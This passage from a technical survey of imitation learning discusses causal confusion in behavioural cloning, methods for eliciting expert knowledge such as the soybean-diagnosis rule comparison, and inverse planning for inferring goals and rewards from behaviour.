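| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

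An engineer who chose between these policies by their held-out error would have picked the one that crashed nearly twice as often.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert's actions depend on. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible subsets, they train a single network that can act on any subset. They then compare subsets by running the policies and scoring the results, or by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree most. Scoring the results fixed most of the problem within tens of episodes on the two control tasks, while DAgger needed hundreds of answers from the expert on one task and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, scoring the results worked but asking the expert did not. The method needs inputs that separate cleanly into causes and non-causes, and raw camera images do not.

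Statistics alone would not have been enough to identify the misleading variable. On one control task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable added about the expert's action once they knew the previous situation and action. The amount was close to zero for all three variables, and it was highest for the misleading one.

### Copying the previous action

The most common misleading input is the expert's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver waiting at a red light. The recorded actions are brake, brake, brake, and then, once the light changes, throttle, throttle, throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action makes only one error on this recording, but a car driven by that policy never moves off. Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't prevent this,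 because clones commonly learn to infer the last action from successive images (*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, 2021).

Wen and colleagues measured how much clones repeat themselves, using six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine, and the clones were more predictable than the experts on all six robots. On the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. The more a clone repeated itself relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some clones controlling a running robot never got it moving.

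Their remedy adds a second network, which predicts the previous action from the clone's internal representation. The clone is trained to make those predictions less accurate. The second network also receives the current action, so the clone loses only the information about the previous action that it doesn't need to choose the current one. This improved performance on a range of tasks. A simpler remedy, which *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) credits to Bansal and colleagues, hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

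### Whether large policies still do this

The problem takes different forms in newer policies. Many robots now use *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a chunk of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older regression policies still copied their past actions too much, while diffusion policies' actions depended on earlier ones far less than the expert's did. Diffusion policies still performed worse with history. On four real tasks that required memory, policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average, and policies with history almost never succeeded on three of the four. When Torne and colleagues also trained the policies to reproduce their past actions, average success rose to 70%.

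That remedy worked less well in a later study, *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Across four other real tasks, average success was 14.4% with the current image alone, 12.8% with history added, and 31.8% with Torne and colleagues' method. The policies with plain history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when the gripper was empty. Sobol Mark and colleagues raised the average to 53.6% by having a separate model pick out the few past moments that mattered, such as when a drawer was opened, and showing the policy only those and the current image.

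They blame the recordings, which contain too few of the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes. In one experiment that strongly supports this, a simulated robot had to type a code. They trained its network to report how many buttons it had already pressed, which was the information it needed. The reports became more accurate on the expert's recordings, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. More demonstrations did eventually close the gap on one real task, so enough extra data can sometimes fix this kind of failure, though it can never fix the coin clone.

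The largest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction. Most of them rely mainly on the current image, according to *MemoryVLA++* (2026), so they have little history to misuse, but they struggle with long tasks that need memory. The scene can still mislead them if they learn to infer the task from it and ignore the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that one such model, trained without any instructions, succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The scene nearly always revealed the task, so the model had little need to learn from the words during training. The similar scores don't prove that the model with instructions ignored them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the scene suggests one task and the instruction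 specifies another. A model that has learned the shortcut carries out the task that the scene suggests.

### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

A hidden fact causes a further problem for policies that remember what they have done. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so in the recordings the opened box always contains the prize. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns this pattern. When the model acts alone, it has to pick a box at random, but it still predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because it treats its own pick as if someone who knew the answer had made it.

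A longer example shows how this can keep a model from learning. A gambler faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best machine, a the machine played and o the result. Someone who watches the expert should update by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

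The middle factor treats the expert's choice as evidence about θ. It should be left out if the model made the choice itself, without knowing θ. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.2 that each machine is the best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If the factor is wrongly kept, the model's probability for machine 3 rises to 0.33 despite the loss. Without the factor, it falls to 0.08.

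Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The faulty model settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice, while the corrected model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

More recordings don't fix this, because the expert knew the hidden fact in all of them. One solution is for an expert who knows that fact to say, after each of the model's own choices, what they would do next. DAgger collects similar answers to deal with unfamiliar situations, and they matter less for that purpose as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. Here the expert's answers are necessary however well the clone predicts. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", so with recordings alone, the engineer has to assume something about what the expert might have known.

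The same thing can happen in text. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually read the menu. A language model that produces the sentence by chance may continue as if the writer had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden fact clear. Their argument applies most directly to models trained only to predict recordings, since training on the results of a model's own actions gives it evidence of what follows from its guesses.

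### Answers without a basis

A related argument applies to the example answers people write to train language models. Suppose a question asks when a village church was built, and the writer looks up the date. If the model has no information about the church, it is in the same position as the coin clone. It scores best by spreading its probability over plausible dates, and it gets no credit for "I don't know" because the writer never gave that answer. Over thousands of such examples, the model learns to answer such questions with a definite date, as if it had looked the date up.

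The argument follows from the training objective, but it doesn't show how many of a real model's false statements come from this source. It does suggest two changes. Writers could answer "I don't know" where the model has no basis for an answer, which requires finding out what the model knows. Alternatively, the model could receive the page the writer consulted.

### What the expert's reasons would repair

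The expert's rule in the coin game is to name the side that is up. A clone that has this rule but can't see the coin still earns 0.5. The rule helps only the engineer, who learns from it that the clone needs a camera.

An engineer who knows that the driver brakes for pedestrians and not for the brake light can solve the problem by covering the dashboard, with no new recordings. But the reason helps only if it changes what the policy responds to. The robot that counted its button presses got worse after its training included correct information about the task. Learning the expert's goals doesn't automatically prevent the confusion either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) surveys work by Tien and colleagues in which programs that inferred goals from people's preferences picked up misleading cues even with large numbers of comparisons.

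In the two-box example, accounting for the expert's reasons lets the model correctly assign a probability of 0.5 to finding the prize, but it will still find the frog half the time. The correction helps much more with the slot machines, because a model that represents its uncertainty can try the other machines and learn from the results.

If the nurse explains that she looks at skin colour, the hospital can add a box for it to the form. If she explains that the wristband comes after the decision, the engineer can delete that column. Both repairs depend on the nurse being able to say how she decides.

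## Asking experts how they decide

How much a nurse can say about her decisions depends partly on how someone asks. Knowledge elicitation means drawing out an expert's rules, cues and reasons. Its methods differ mainly in whether experts talk during the task or afterwards, and in how much the interviewer guides them.

### Four methods

A structured interview steers the expert the most. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide for designing tests of surgical skill, organises the interview by the steps of the operation. At each step the interviewer asks what is missing from the description, what good and bad performance look like, what errors the surgeon has made or seen, and which skills the step needs. The interviewer also asks which step matters most for the patient and why repeat operations are usually needed. The guide generally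 suggests more than 15 experts and allows three to six months.

In a *think-aloud protocol*, the expert talks while doing the task. The nurse works through cases and says whatever passes through her mind, and the interviewer speaks only to remind her to keep talking. Someone then transcribes the recording, cuts it into short statements and sorts them into categories such as "notices a sign" or "considers a diagnosis". *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* uses the term "protocol analysis" for this sorting. It also lists cued recall, in which probe questions help people remember what they were thinking. Cued recall suits work that is too urgent for the expert to describe while doing it.

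The *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989, came out of interviews with fire commanders. With a nurse it would go roughly like this:

1. Ask her for a difficult case in which her own judgement made a difference, and let her tell it without interruption.
2. Tell the story back to her and build a timeline, marking each point where she could have acted differently.
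3. Return to each of those points and ask what she noticed, what she wanted to achieve, what she expected to happen and what else she considered.
4. Change the facts. Would she have decided the same way if the pulse had been fast? What would a new nurse have missed?

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method with experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, who can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before the laboratory results arrive. The nurses described 70 signs, and 25 of them were not in the medical literature when the study came out in 1993, so a form based on that literature would have missed them.

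*Cognitive task analysis* is a broader name for projects that combine such techniques. The consultancy Global Cognition cites a count of more than 100 varieties. Most start from manuals and case reports, go on to interviews and observation, check the results with other experts, and end in tables or training material. For example, *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* analyses vertebroplasty, in which a surgeon injects cement into a damaged vertebra. The analysis divided the operation into 6 steps, with 21 sub-steps for the surgeon, 20 for the nurse and 22 for the anaesthetist. The surgeon and the nurse shared 18 sub-steps, while the anaesthetist shared only 5 with either of them. In 1998 Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published a lighter version, applied cognitive task analysis. According to Commoncog's *An easier method for extracting tacit knowledge*,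 its four techniques are much easier to use than the critical decision method.

### From a sentence to a rule that runs

A trainee can use common sense to fill the gaps in a table of steps, but a program needs every gap filled in advance. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), Michalski, Davis and colleagues explain how they did this for PLANT/ds, an expert system that asked growers about their plants. A plant pathologist's account of powdery mildew is roughly that it appears in August or September, the leaves look abnormal, and there is mildew on their upper surface. Dry weather and normal or above-normal temperatures make it more likely.

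The engineers first turned each phrase into a test that a grower could answer:

- A: the month is August or September.
- B: the leaves are abnormal.
- C: mildew is growing on the upper surface of the leaves.
- D: rainfall is below normal.
- E: the temperature is normal or higher.

Each test scores 1 if the plant passes and 0 if it fails. The pathologist treated the first three as essential and the other two as supporting evidence, so the engineers gave the groups different weights. The rule then reads:

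IF 0.8 × (A + B + C)/3 + 0.2 × (D + E)/2 is at least 0.65, and no other disease scores higher, THEN diagnose powdery mildew.

A field in August with abnormal leaves, mildew on top of them, normal rain and normal temperatures passes every test except D and scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 for powdery mildew. Given the other symptoms the grower reported, the rule for downy mildew, a related disease, gives 0.79. PLANT/ds would put powdery mildew first and list downy mildew as an alternative, because it lists every disease within 0.2 of the top score. If the mildew is underneath the leaves instead, downy mildew rises to 0.9 and powdery mildew drops to 0.63, which is too low to be listed.

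The pathologist supplied the tests in this rule, and the engineers worked out the arithmetic. They assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and found the threshold of 0.65 by experiment. They also tried other ways of combining the tests, such as taking the lowest score in a group instead of the average, so that one failed essential test would have reduced the first part of the score to zero. If a rule performs badly, the expert may have explained their reasoning poorly, or the engineers may have translated a good explanation poorly.

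### The soybean comparison

PLANT/ds had a second set of rules, which Ryszard Michalski's induction program had derived from 307 diagnosed cases. This allowed the best-known comparison between asking experts and learning from examples, which Michie described in his 1984 lecture. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, helped to write rules for 19 diseases, and these were right for 83% of 376 new cases. The induced rules got only one of the 376 wrong, an accuracy of over 99%. Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

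Michalski and Richard Chilausky's own results are different. Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990), in *An overview of some recent machine learning research and applications*, give the outcome of their 1980 paper as 98% for the induced rules and 72% for the expert's. The 1983 article has the same result in more detail, for 340 test cases:

| | Expert's rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
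| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The 1980 paper has fewer cases than the public files because it left out the four rarest diseases. The public files contain 307 training cases and 376 test cases of 19 diseases, and without those four diseases 290 and 340 remain. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham went through the data in 1990 and 1991, and her notes are in Bloedorn (1992), *Soybean data explanation*.

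The extra cases cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The expert's rules ranked the right disease first in about 244 of the 340 cases. Had they also got all 36 extra cases right, they would have scored 280 out of 376, or 74%, still well short of 83%. If any listed disease counted as correct, they would have scored at least 87% even with all 36 extra cases wrong, which is too high. The 83% must come from different rules or a different method of scoring. Michie credits it to an earlier paper, Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease Diagnostic Rules*, so the figure probably describes an earlier version of the system.

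The induced rules score higher on every measure, by 26 percentage points if only the first choice counts and by 3 if the whole list does. Jacobsen's rules nearly always included the right disease among the three or so they listed, but were less reliable at ranking it first. This resembles Dawes's finding that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining the information, except that here the engineers had chosen the weights.

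The comparison also doesn't show that a machine can do without the expert. Michalski and colleagues describe choosing 41 descriptors, such as the colour of a canker or the presence of halos round a leaf spot, that were relevant to the diseases and that a grower could judge without a microscope. Choosing them took knowledge of plant pathology, and the induction program was given the finished list. Nor did anyone test Jacobsen on the 340 cases. The program had learned from plant pathologists' diagnoses, so its rules were in effect a clone of their decisions with a horizon of 1. The experiment is good evidence of a gap between what an expert said and what experts did, but it isn't evidence that the program was better at diagnosis than a pathologist looking at the plant.

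The data had problems as well. Edwards found 144 test cases that recorded a normal stem for a plant that had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". She could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules and suspected that her copy differed from the original. For one disease, phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert's rule required normal or heavy rain, while the induced rule required normal or light rain. The public data agreed with the induced rule, but another file from Michalski agreed with the expert, so some of the expert's apparent errors on that disease may have been errors in the records. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, adds that both sets of rules handled incomplete information badly.

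Brian Bloomfield of the Open University doubted that induction had avoided the bottleneck. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, he asked why experts who can't fully explain their decisions should be trusted to choose the right examples and features. He gave a commercial induction program, Expert-Ease, ten points on a graph, each labelled as on or off the line X = Y. The program divided the graph into rectangles and never found the rule.

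In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied that experts had regularly been found able to supply good examples, and cited the soybean figures of 83% and 99%. They disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that made Expert-Ease. They also pointed out that no rule can go beyond the language available for stating it. Adding a feature for whether X equals Y makes the problem trivial, and a person writing rules by hand needs the right features just as much. This is a fair reply about induction, but in making it they concede Bloomfield's point about the expert, because someone who understands the task has to think of that feature.

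### What people can report about their own thinking

Jacobsen may have been unable to state his rules, or he may have stated rules that he didn't use. Psychologists had been arguing about the second possibility since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know* in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

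Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. When asked to explain a choice, people work out a plausible cause from general ideas about why people do such things. In several of the studies they discussed, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the participants. Similarly, a nurse who says she went by the blood pressure may be repeating what every nurse learns in training.

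Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what one asks for and when. They argued that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to at the moment, because the thought is already in short-term memory and they only have to voice it. Reports become unreliable when the interviewer asks for causes or for a general rule covering many cases, or waits until the memory has faded, because the person then has to infer the answer. The shoppers were asked after the event to name a cause that they had probably never attended to.

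Later evidence supports part of this reply. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 comparisons between people who talked while working and people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no measurable effect on how well people performed, although it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain themselves as they worked did change their performance. These results suggest that thinking aloud doesn't disturb the thinking, but they don't show that people report all of it.

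The two sides agree about the skills that matter most for cloning. With enough practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps, so by Ericsson and Simon's theory they have nothing to report about them. The engineers who built expert systems mostly asked for general rules, which are among the least reliable kinds of report according to the theory. A think-aloud session should be more trustworthy for a difficult case that the nurse has to reason through, and yield very little for one that she recognises at a glance. The critical decision method falls between asking for general rules and thinking aloud, because it relies on memory, but only of one particular case.

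Michie claimed that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can articulate. This would fit the theory if complex skills rest on more of these practised steps. The soybean experiment can't test the claim, because it covered only one task. Michie also noticed the opposite fault, that experts commonly name measurements that the induction program then doesn't use. He suspected that these measurements might still help the expert, as superstitions help an athlete.

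### Counting what experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach a procedure. Three experts were filmed teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Interviews with three other surgeons supplied a reference list of 46 steps. On average the teachers left out 51% of the 27 actions, 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73% of the 5 decisions. When interviewed later, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer probed.

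*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* quotes similar figures, with medical experts typically omitting about 70% of the critical decisions and describing 22% more steps when prompted. The second figure is a gain of 22 percentage points, from 44% to 66%, so the experts describe 50% more steps when prompted.

There were few surgeons, and only five of the items were decisions. Some omissions may also have been deliberate, since a teacher needn't mention what the students can see. But the reference list came from interviews too, so it would leave out any step that none of the surgeons could put into words, and the true share of missing knowledge could be higher. The teachers described their actions more fully than their decisions, which is unfortunate for someone copying decisions, because a recording would have captured the actions anyway.

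Probing does seem to bring out something useful. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis had a large advantage over other training (0.87 standard deviations). But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, warn that in earlier studies the courses built on these interviews were also designed differently, so the interviews may not account for all of the advantage.

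### Asking what the controls do

In CHURPS, a method Bain and Sammut describe, Stirling (1995) asked experts to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity they are trying to manage. Experts could answer this question even about skills they couldn't describe, and they never had to say what they would do.

A planning program then chose which controls to use. In one example there are five controls and three quantities, X, Y and Z, and the task is to double Y while keeping the other two steady. Control C has the most influence on Y, at 0.7, so the program chooses C. But C also has an influence of 0.2 on Z, so the program adds Z to its list of things to correct. It assigns control B to Z rather than control A, because A would disturb X.

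An expert doesn't reason like this in the middle of a task, so Stirling had the program do the reasoning beforehand. It made a plan for every combination of error sizes in the quantities (zero, small or large) and broken controls. With three quantities and five controls, there are 3³ × 2⁵ = 864 combinations. C4.5, the induction program that had produced the flight clones, then compressed the plans into short decision trees. One tree corrects X with control A, or with D if A is broken, or with F if both are broken. A clone could learn these substitutions only from recordings of people working with broken controls.

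Stirling used CHURPS to control a simulated steel-rolling mill and the same simulated aircraft as in *Learning to Fly*. According to Bain and Sammut, its controllers were smoother and more robust than the clones. They also needed much more help from the expert, beyond the influence numbers. For the big left turn, the clones' designers specified only where to begin and the range of headings at which to stop. CHURPS also needed a target bank angle of 25°, give or take 2°, and limits on the nose angle, airspeed and rate of climb.

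Because of this extra guidance, we can't tell from the result how much of the improvement came from the influence numbers. The result does show that an expert who can't describe a skill may still know a lot that is useful for building a controller. The finished controller works towards the expert's goals using the expert's beliefs about the controls, but it isn't a copy of the expert and may fly in a way that no pilot would.

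### Language models as interviewers and coders

Interviewing people is slow, and so is transcribing and sorting what they say. Recent studies have tried using language models for both. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people talking as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the speech and turned each recording into a graph of the calculations the player had tried. Its agreement with human coders was moderate. The game is a favourable case because each step is a calculation that people can easily say out loud. A nurse's remark that a patient "looks wrong" would be much harder to code.

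In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reconstructs undocumented facts about a company's data by questioning one employee after another. It recovered 94.9% of the knowledge in full. But the employees were simulated and their knowledge was already in words, so the result measures how well the agent finds the right person to ask and is little evidence about skills that nobody can articulate.

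*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (December 2025) reports on interviews in which Anthropic's model Claude asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work. About 65% described AI as mainly assisting them and 35% as mainly doing tasks for them, whereas Anthropic's records of how people used Claude showed a nearly even split. The interviews and the records covered different people, which could explain the difference even if everyone described their own work accurately. Still, Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted this kind of mismatch, and interviewing more people would not remove it.

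None of these studies turned experts' answers into rules and ran the rules on new cases, as the builders of PUFF and PLANT/ds did. An engineer therefore can't infer from a high score for coding or recall how often a policy built from those answers would agree with the expert.

### What a stated rule is good for

The nurse can tell an engineer to ignore a normal pulse in anyone who takes beta-blockers, even if no such patient appears in the recordings. That one sentence covers a case that a clone might need thousands of records to encounter. Stirling's controllers could deal with broken controls for the same reason.

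Other people can also read the rule and object to it. Edwards discovered the conflict over phyllosticta leaf spot by comparing two rules that differed on rain, and she could then look for the records responsible. If either diagnosis had come from a large neural network, she would have had no such rule to compare. Reading a rule can show whether it makes sense, but Bloomfield points out that an expert may find a rule plausible without ever using it. He also worried that experts play a role in interviews and tend to say what the engineer would like to hear.

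None of these methods ensures that a stated rule matches the expert's decisions. Training pushes a clone towards agreement with the recordings, but an elicited rule can be wrong about the most ordinary cases, as Jacobsen's first choices were wrong more than a quarter of the time. We can check for this by testing the rule against decisions the expert has made. If it agrees with the nurse on 300 randomly chosen patients in a row, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees with her on no more than about 1% of such patients. Testing a clone involves the same calculation and the same kind of recordings.

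Such a test is least informative about the rare cases that made the rule worth asking for. If one patient in 1,000 is like the woman who fell from the horse, there is a 74% chance that the 300 will include nobody like her. The hospital would then have to rely on the nurse's own account of how she treats such patients, although a cardiologist could read the rule and judge whether it is safe.

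## Inferring an expert's goals and beliefs from behaviour

A nurse who can't explain a decision still had a reason for it, and her records may contain clues to that reason. If she keeps sending in patients who look fairly well but could be bleeding internally, she is probably trying to prevent a later collapse. An engineer who inferred her goal could build a program that plans for the same goal, even with kinds of patient the nurse has never met.

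Psychologists call inferring a person's goals and beliefs from their actions *inverse planning*, because it reverses planning, which goes from goals and beliefs to actions. Engineers call it *inverse reinforcement learning* when the aim is to infer a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it.

### Working backwards from actions

The method needs an assumption about how someone with a given reward function would choose. The usual one is a *softmax planner*, which picks action a in situation o with probability

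π_R(a | o) = exp(β Q_R(o, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_R(o, a′)).

Q_R(o, a) is the total reward the planner can expect if it takes action a now and plans well afterwards. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the planner chooses at random, and at a very high β it nearly always takes the best action. The probability of a reward function R, given a trace, is then

P(R | trace) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | o₁) × … × π_R(a_T | o_T),

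where P(R) is how plausible R seemed beforehand. The product after P(R) is the same likelihood that cloning maximises. A clone can be any policy the learner can represent, but here the only candidates are policies that come from planning for some reward.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the observer has to infer beliefs as well. A hungry student leaves his office. He can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot but can't see the far spot, which is behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. A third truck, which sells Mexican food, has not come to campus that day.

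Suppose an observer starts with equal odds on each truck being the student's favourite, and assumes that he takes a step that suits his wishes with probability 0.88 and one that doesn't with probability 0.12. Someone who liked Korean food best would probably not have walked past it, which gives 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.11. Someone who liked Lebanese food best would probably not have turned back, which gives 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11. Someone who hoped for the Mexican truck, with Korean as second choice, would have done both, which gives 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. Dividing by the total gives a 79% probability that the Mexican truck is his favourite, although it never appears in the scene. This explanation works only if the student believed the Mexican truck might be behind the building.

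For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the full calculation as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

S is the situation, P is what the person sees, and D is their desires. B₀ and B₁ are their beliefs before and after looking, B is both together, and A is their action. From right to left, the factors are the observer's starting assumptions, what someone in that place would see, how seeing it would change their beliefs, and how they would then act.

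### How well this matches people's guesses

Sixteen people who watched the student's walk as an animation also judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed its truck was probably there. The model's output matched these judgements, and it closely predicted people's ratings across many other scenarios in two experiments. A simpler model, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, could not account for these joint judgements about beliefs and desires.

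An earlier study by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action understanding as inverse planning*, covered only goals. People watched a figure move through a maze and guessed where it was heading, where it had been heading (asked afterwards), or where it would go next. The researchers report that inverse planning predicted these judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy" when the models allowed goals to change on the way or include stops.

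These experiments test a theory of how people infer what others want and believe. They don't test whether those inferences are correct, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no desires. The 2017 team also set β to fit the participants' ratings. If people tend to see more purpose in behaviour than there is, a model that matches their judgements will have the same bias, so an engineer who wants to know a real nurse's goals needs other evidence.

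### Pilots, poles and cranes

Researchers who cloned the behaviour of pilots and crane operators came to a similar idea because their clones were so brittle. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* points out that an operator's action depends on the current goal as well as the state of the machine. The goal is a hidden input because it exists only in the operator's head.

Bratko also describes a clone that succeeded at a task but did it differently from its expert. Two students had learned to move a simulated cart to the middle of a track while keeping a pole balanced on it. They spent about a week trying and failing to write their skill down as a program, although a one-line formula can do the task. One of them then cloned his own recordings, and the clone reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he had. Bratko learned more about the student's method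 by replacing the exact measurements with rough categories, such as "pole leaning left". The resulting decision tree suggested that the student let the pole swing back and forth and timed his pushes by the swing.

GRAIL, a method that Bain and Sammut tried on the simulated aircraft from *Learning to Fly*, learns two sets of rules from recordings of a pilot. The *effects* rules describe what the controls do, for example how fast the nose rises at each elevator setting. The *goals* rules describe what the pilot seems to be aiming for. For take-off, one set of goals rules gives a steep nose-up angle between about 68 and 1,919 feet and lowers it in two steps as the plane nears 2,000 feet. About five times a second, the program compares the target angle with the current one, works out how fast the nose should move, and looks up the elevator setting that comes closest to producing that speed.

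| | Older clone | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off: lines of code | 221 | 65 |
| Take-off: recorded flights used | 30 | 1 |
| Landing: lines of code | 8,542 | 680 |
| Landing: recorded flights used | 30 | 5 |

GRAIL learned from one take-off and the older clone from 30, but GRAIL still used more than half as many examples (1,014 compared with 1,804) because it sampled each flight at regular intervals instead of only when the pilot moved a control. GRAIL made a reasonable approach to the runway but did not yet land as well as the older clone. Bain and Sammut expected it to cope better with new starting conditions but had not shown that it did.

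GRAIL's effects rules are described as an approximation of the pilot's own model of the aircraft, but they come from how the aircraft actually responded. If a pilot had a mistaken belief about the throttle, GRAIL would learn how the throttle really works and might then infer the wrong goal for the pilot.

In 1997 Dorian Šuc and Ivan Bratko built a goal-based controller for the simulated crane. According to Camacho and Brazdil, their program first learned an approximate model of how the crane moves, then used it to identify the operator's subgoals at each stage. The program could find the stages itself, whereas the designers of the flight clones had supplied them by hand. A standard method from control theory then steered the crane towards each subgoal. These controllers had no difficulty with the swinging rope and did better than the earlier crane clones. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural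 Cloning* (2000), Šuc and Bratko report that learning the operator's path and the machine's behaviour separately had usually worked better than learning actions directly.

### Planning again when conditions change

If the Mexican truck is in the near spot tomorrow, a clone of the student's walk may still go past it, look round the corner and come back, because the student did so in the recording, whereas a program that has inferred that Mexican food is his favourite goes straight to the truck.

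Psychologists use a similar change to test whether infants see a movement as aimed at an object or at a place. Someone repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, and the experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. Infants of five and nine months look longer when the hand goes to the old place and takes the other toy, which suggests that they expected the person to reach for the same toy as before. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, adapts this and similar experiments to test machines. The deep-learning models tested, which had learned to predict an agent's movements, did not reason as infants do.

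Engineers have the same problem when they record drivers on a closed track and want the program to drive in a city, an example from *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026). *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a cloned policy can behave meaninglessly when it is moved to a new environment. An inferred reward lets the program make a new plan for that environment, provided the reward is correct and the program knows how the environment works.

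### Strong preference or steady choice

Even in the simplest case, though, the recordings may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose the nurse has two options and "now" is worth Δ more to her than "wait". A softmax planner then chooses "now" with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

This is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, both when Δ = 2 and β = 1 and when Δ = 1 and β = 2. The nurse may care a lot and choose erratically, or care half as much and choose more consistently. Her choices depend only on the product βΔ, so we cannot separate the two factors, however many similar patients we observe.

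This is often harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. But it matters if her consistency varies. Suppose she sends in 88% of such patients by day and only 73% at night. Tiredness could have halved β, or she could care half as much about patients who arrive at night. A program meant to carry out her wishes without her tiredness should treat night patients like day patients if the cause is tiredness, but not if she cares less about them.

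### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Fixing β removes that ambiguity but leaves another. As Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, such a planner's choices tell us only how much worse each action is than the best one in the same situation. Many reward functions produce the same differences. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. Then the reward

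r′(o, a) = r(o, a) + Φ(o) − γ E[Φ(o′) | o, a],

where o′ is the next situation, leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. It raises the value of every action in situation o by the same amount, Φ(o), so the comparison between actions doesn't change. This is called *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that recordings from one environment identify a reward for situations and actions only up to such changes, however rich the recordings are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous situations and actions.

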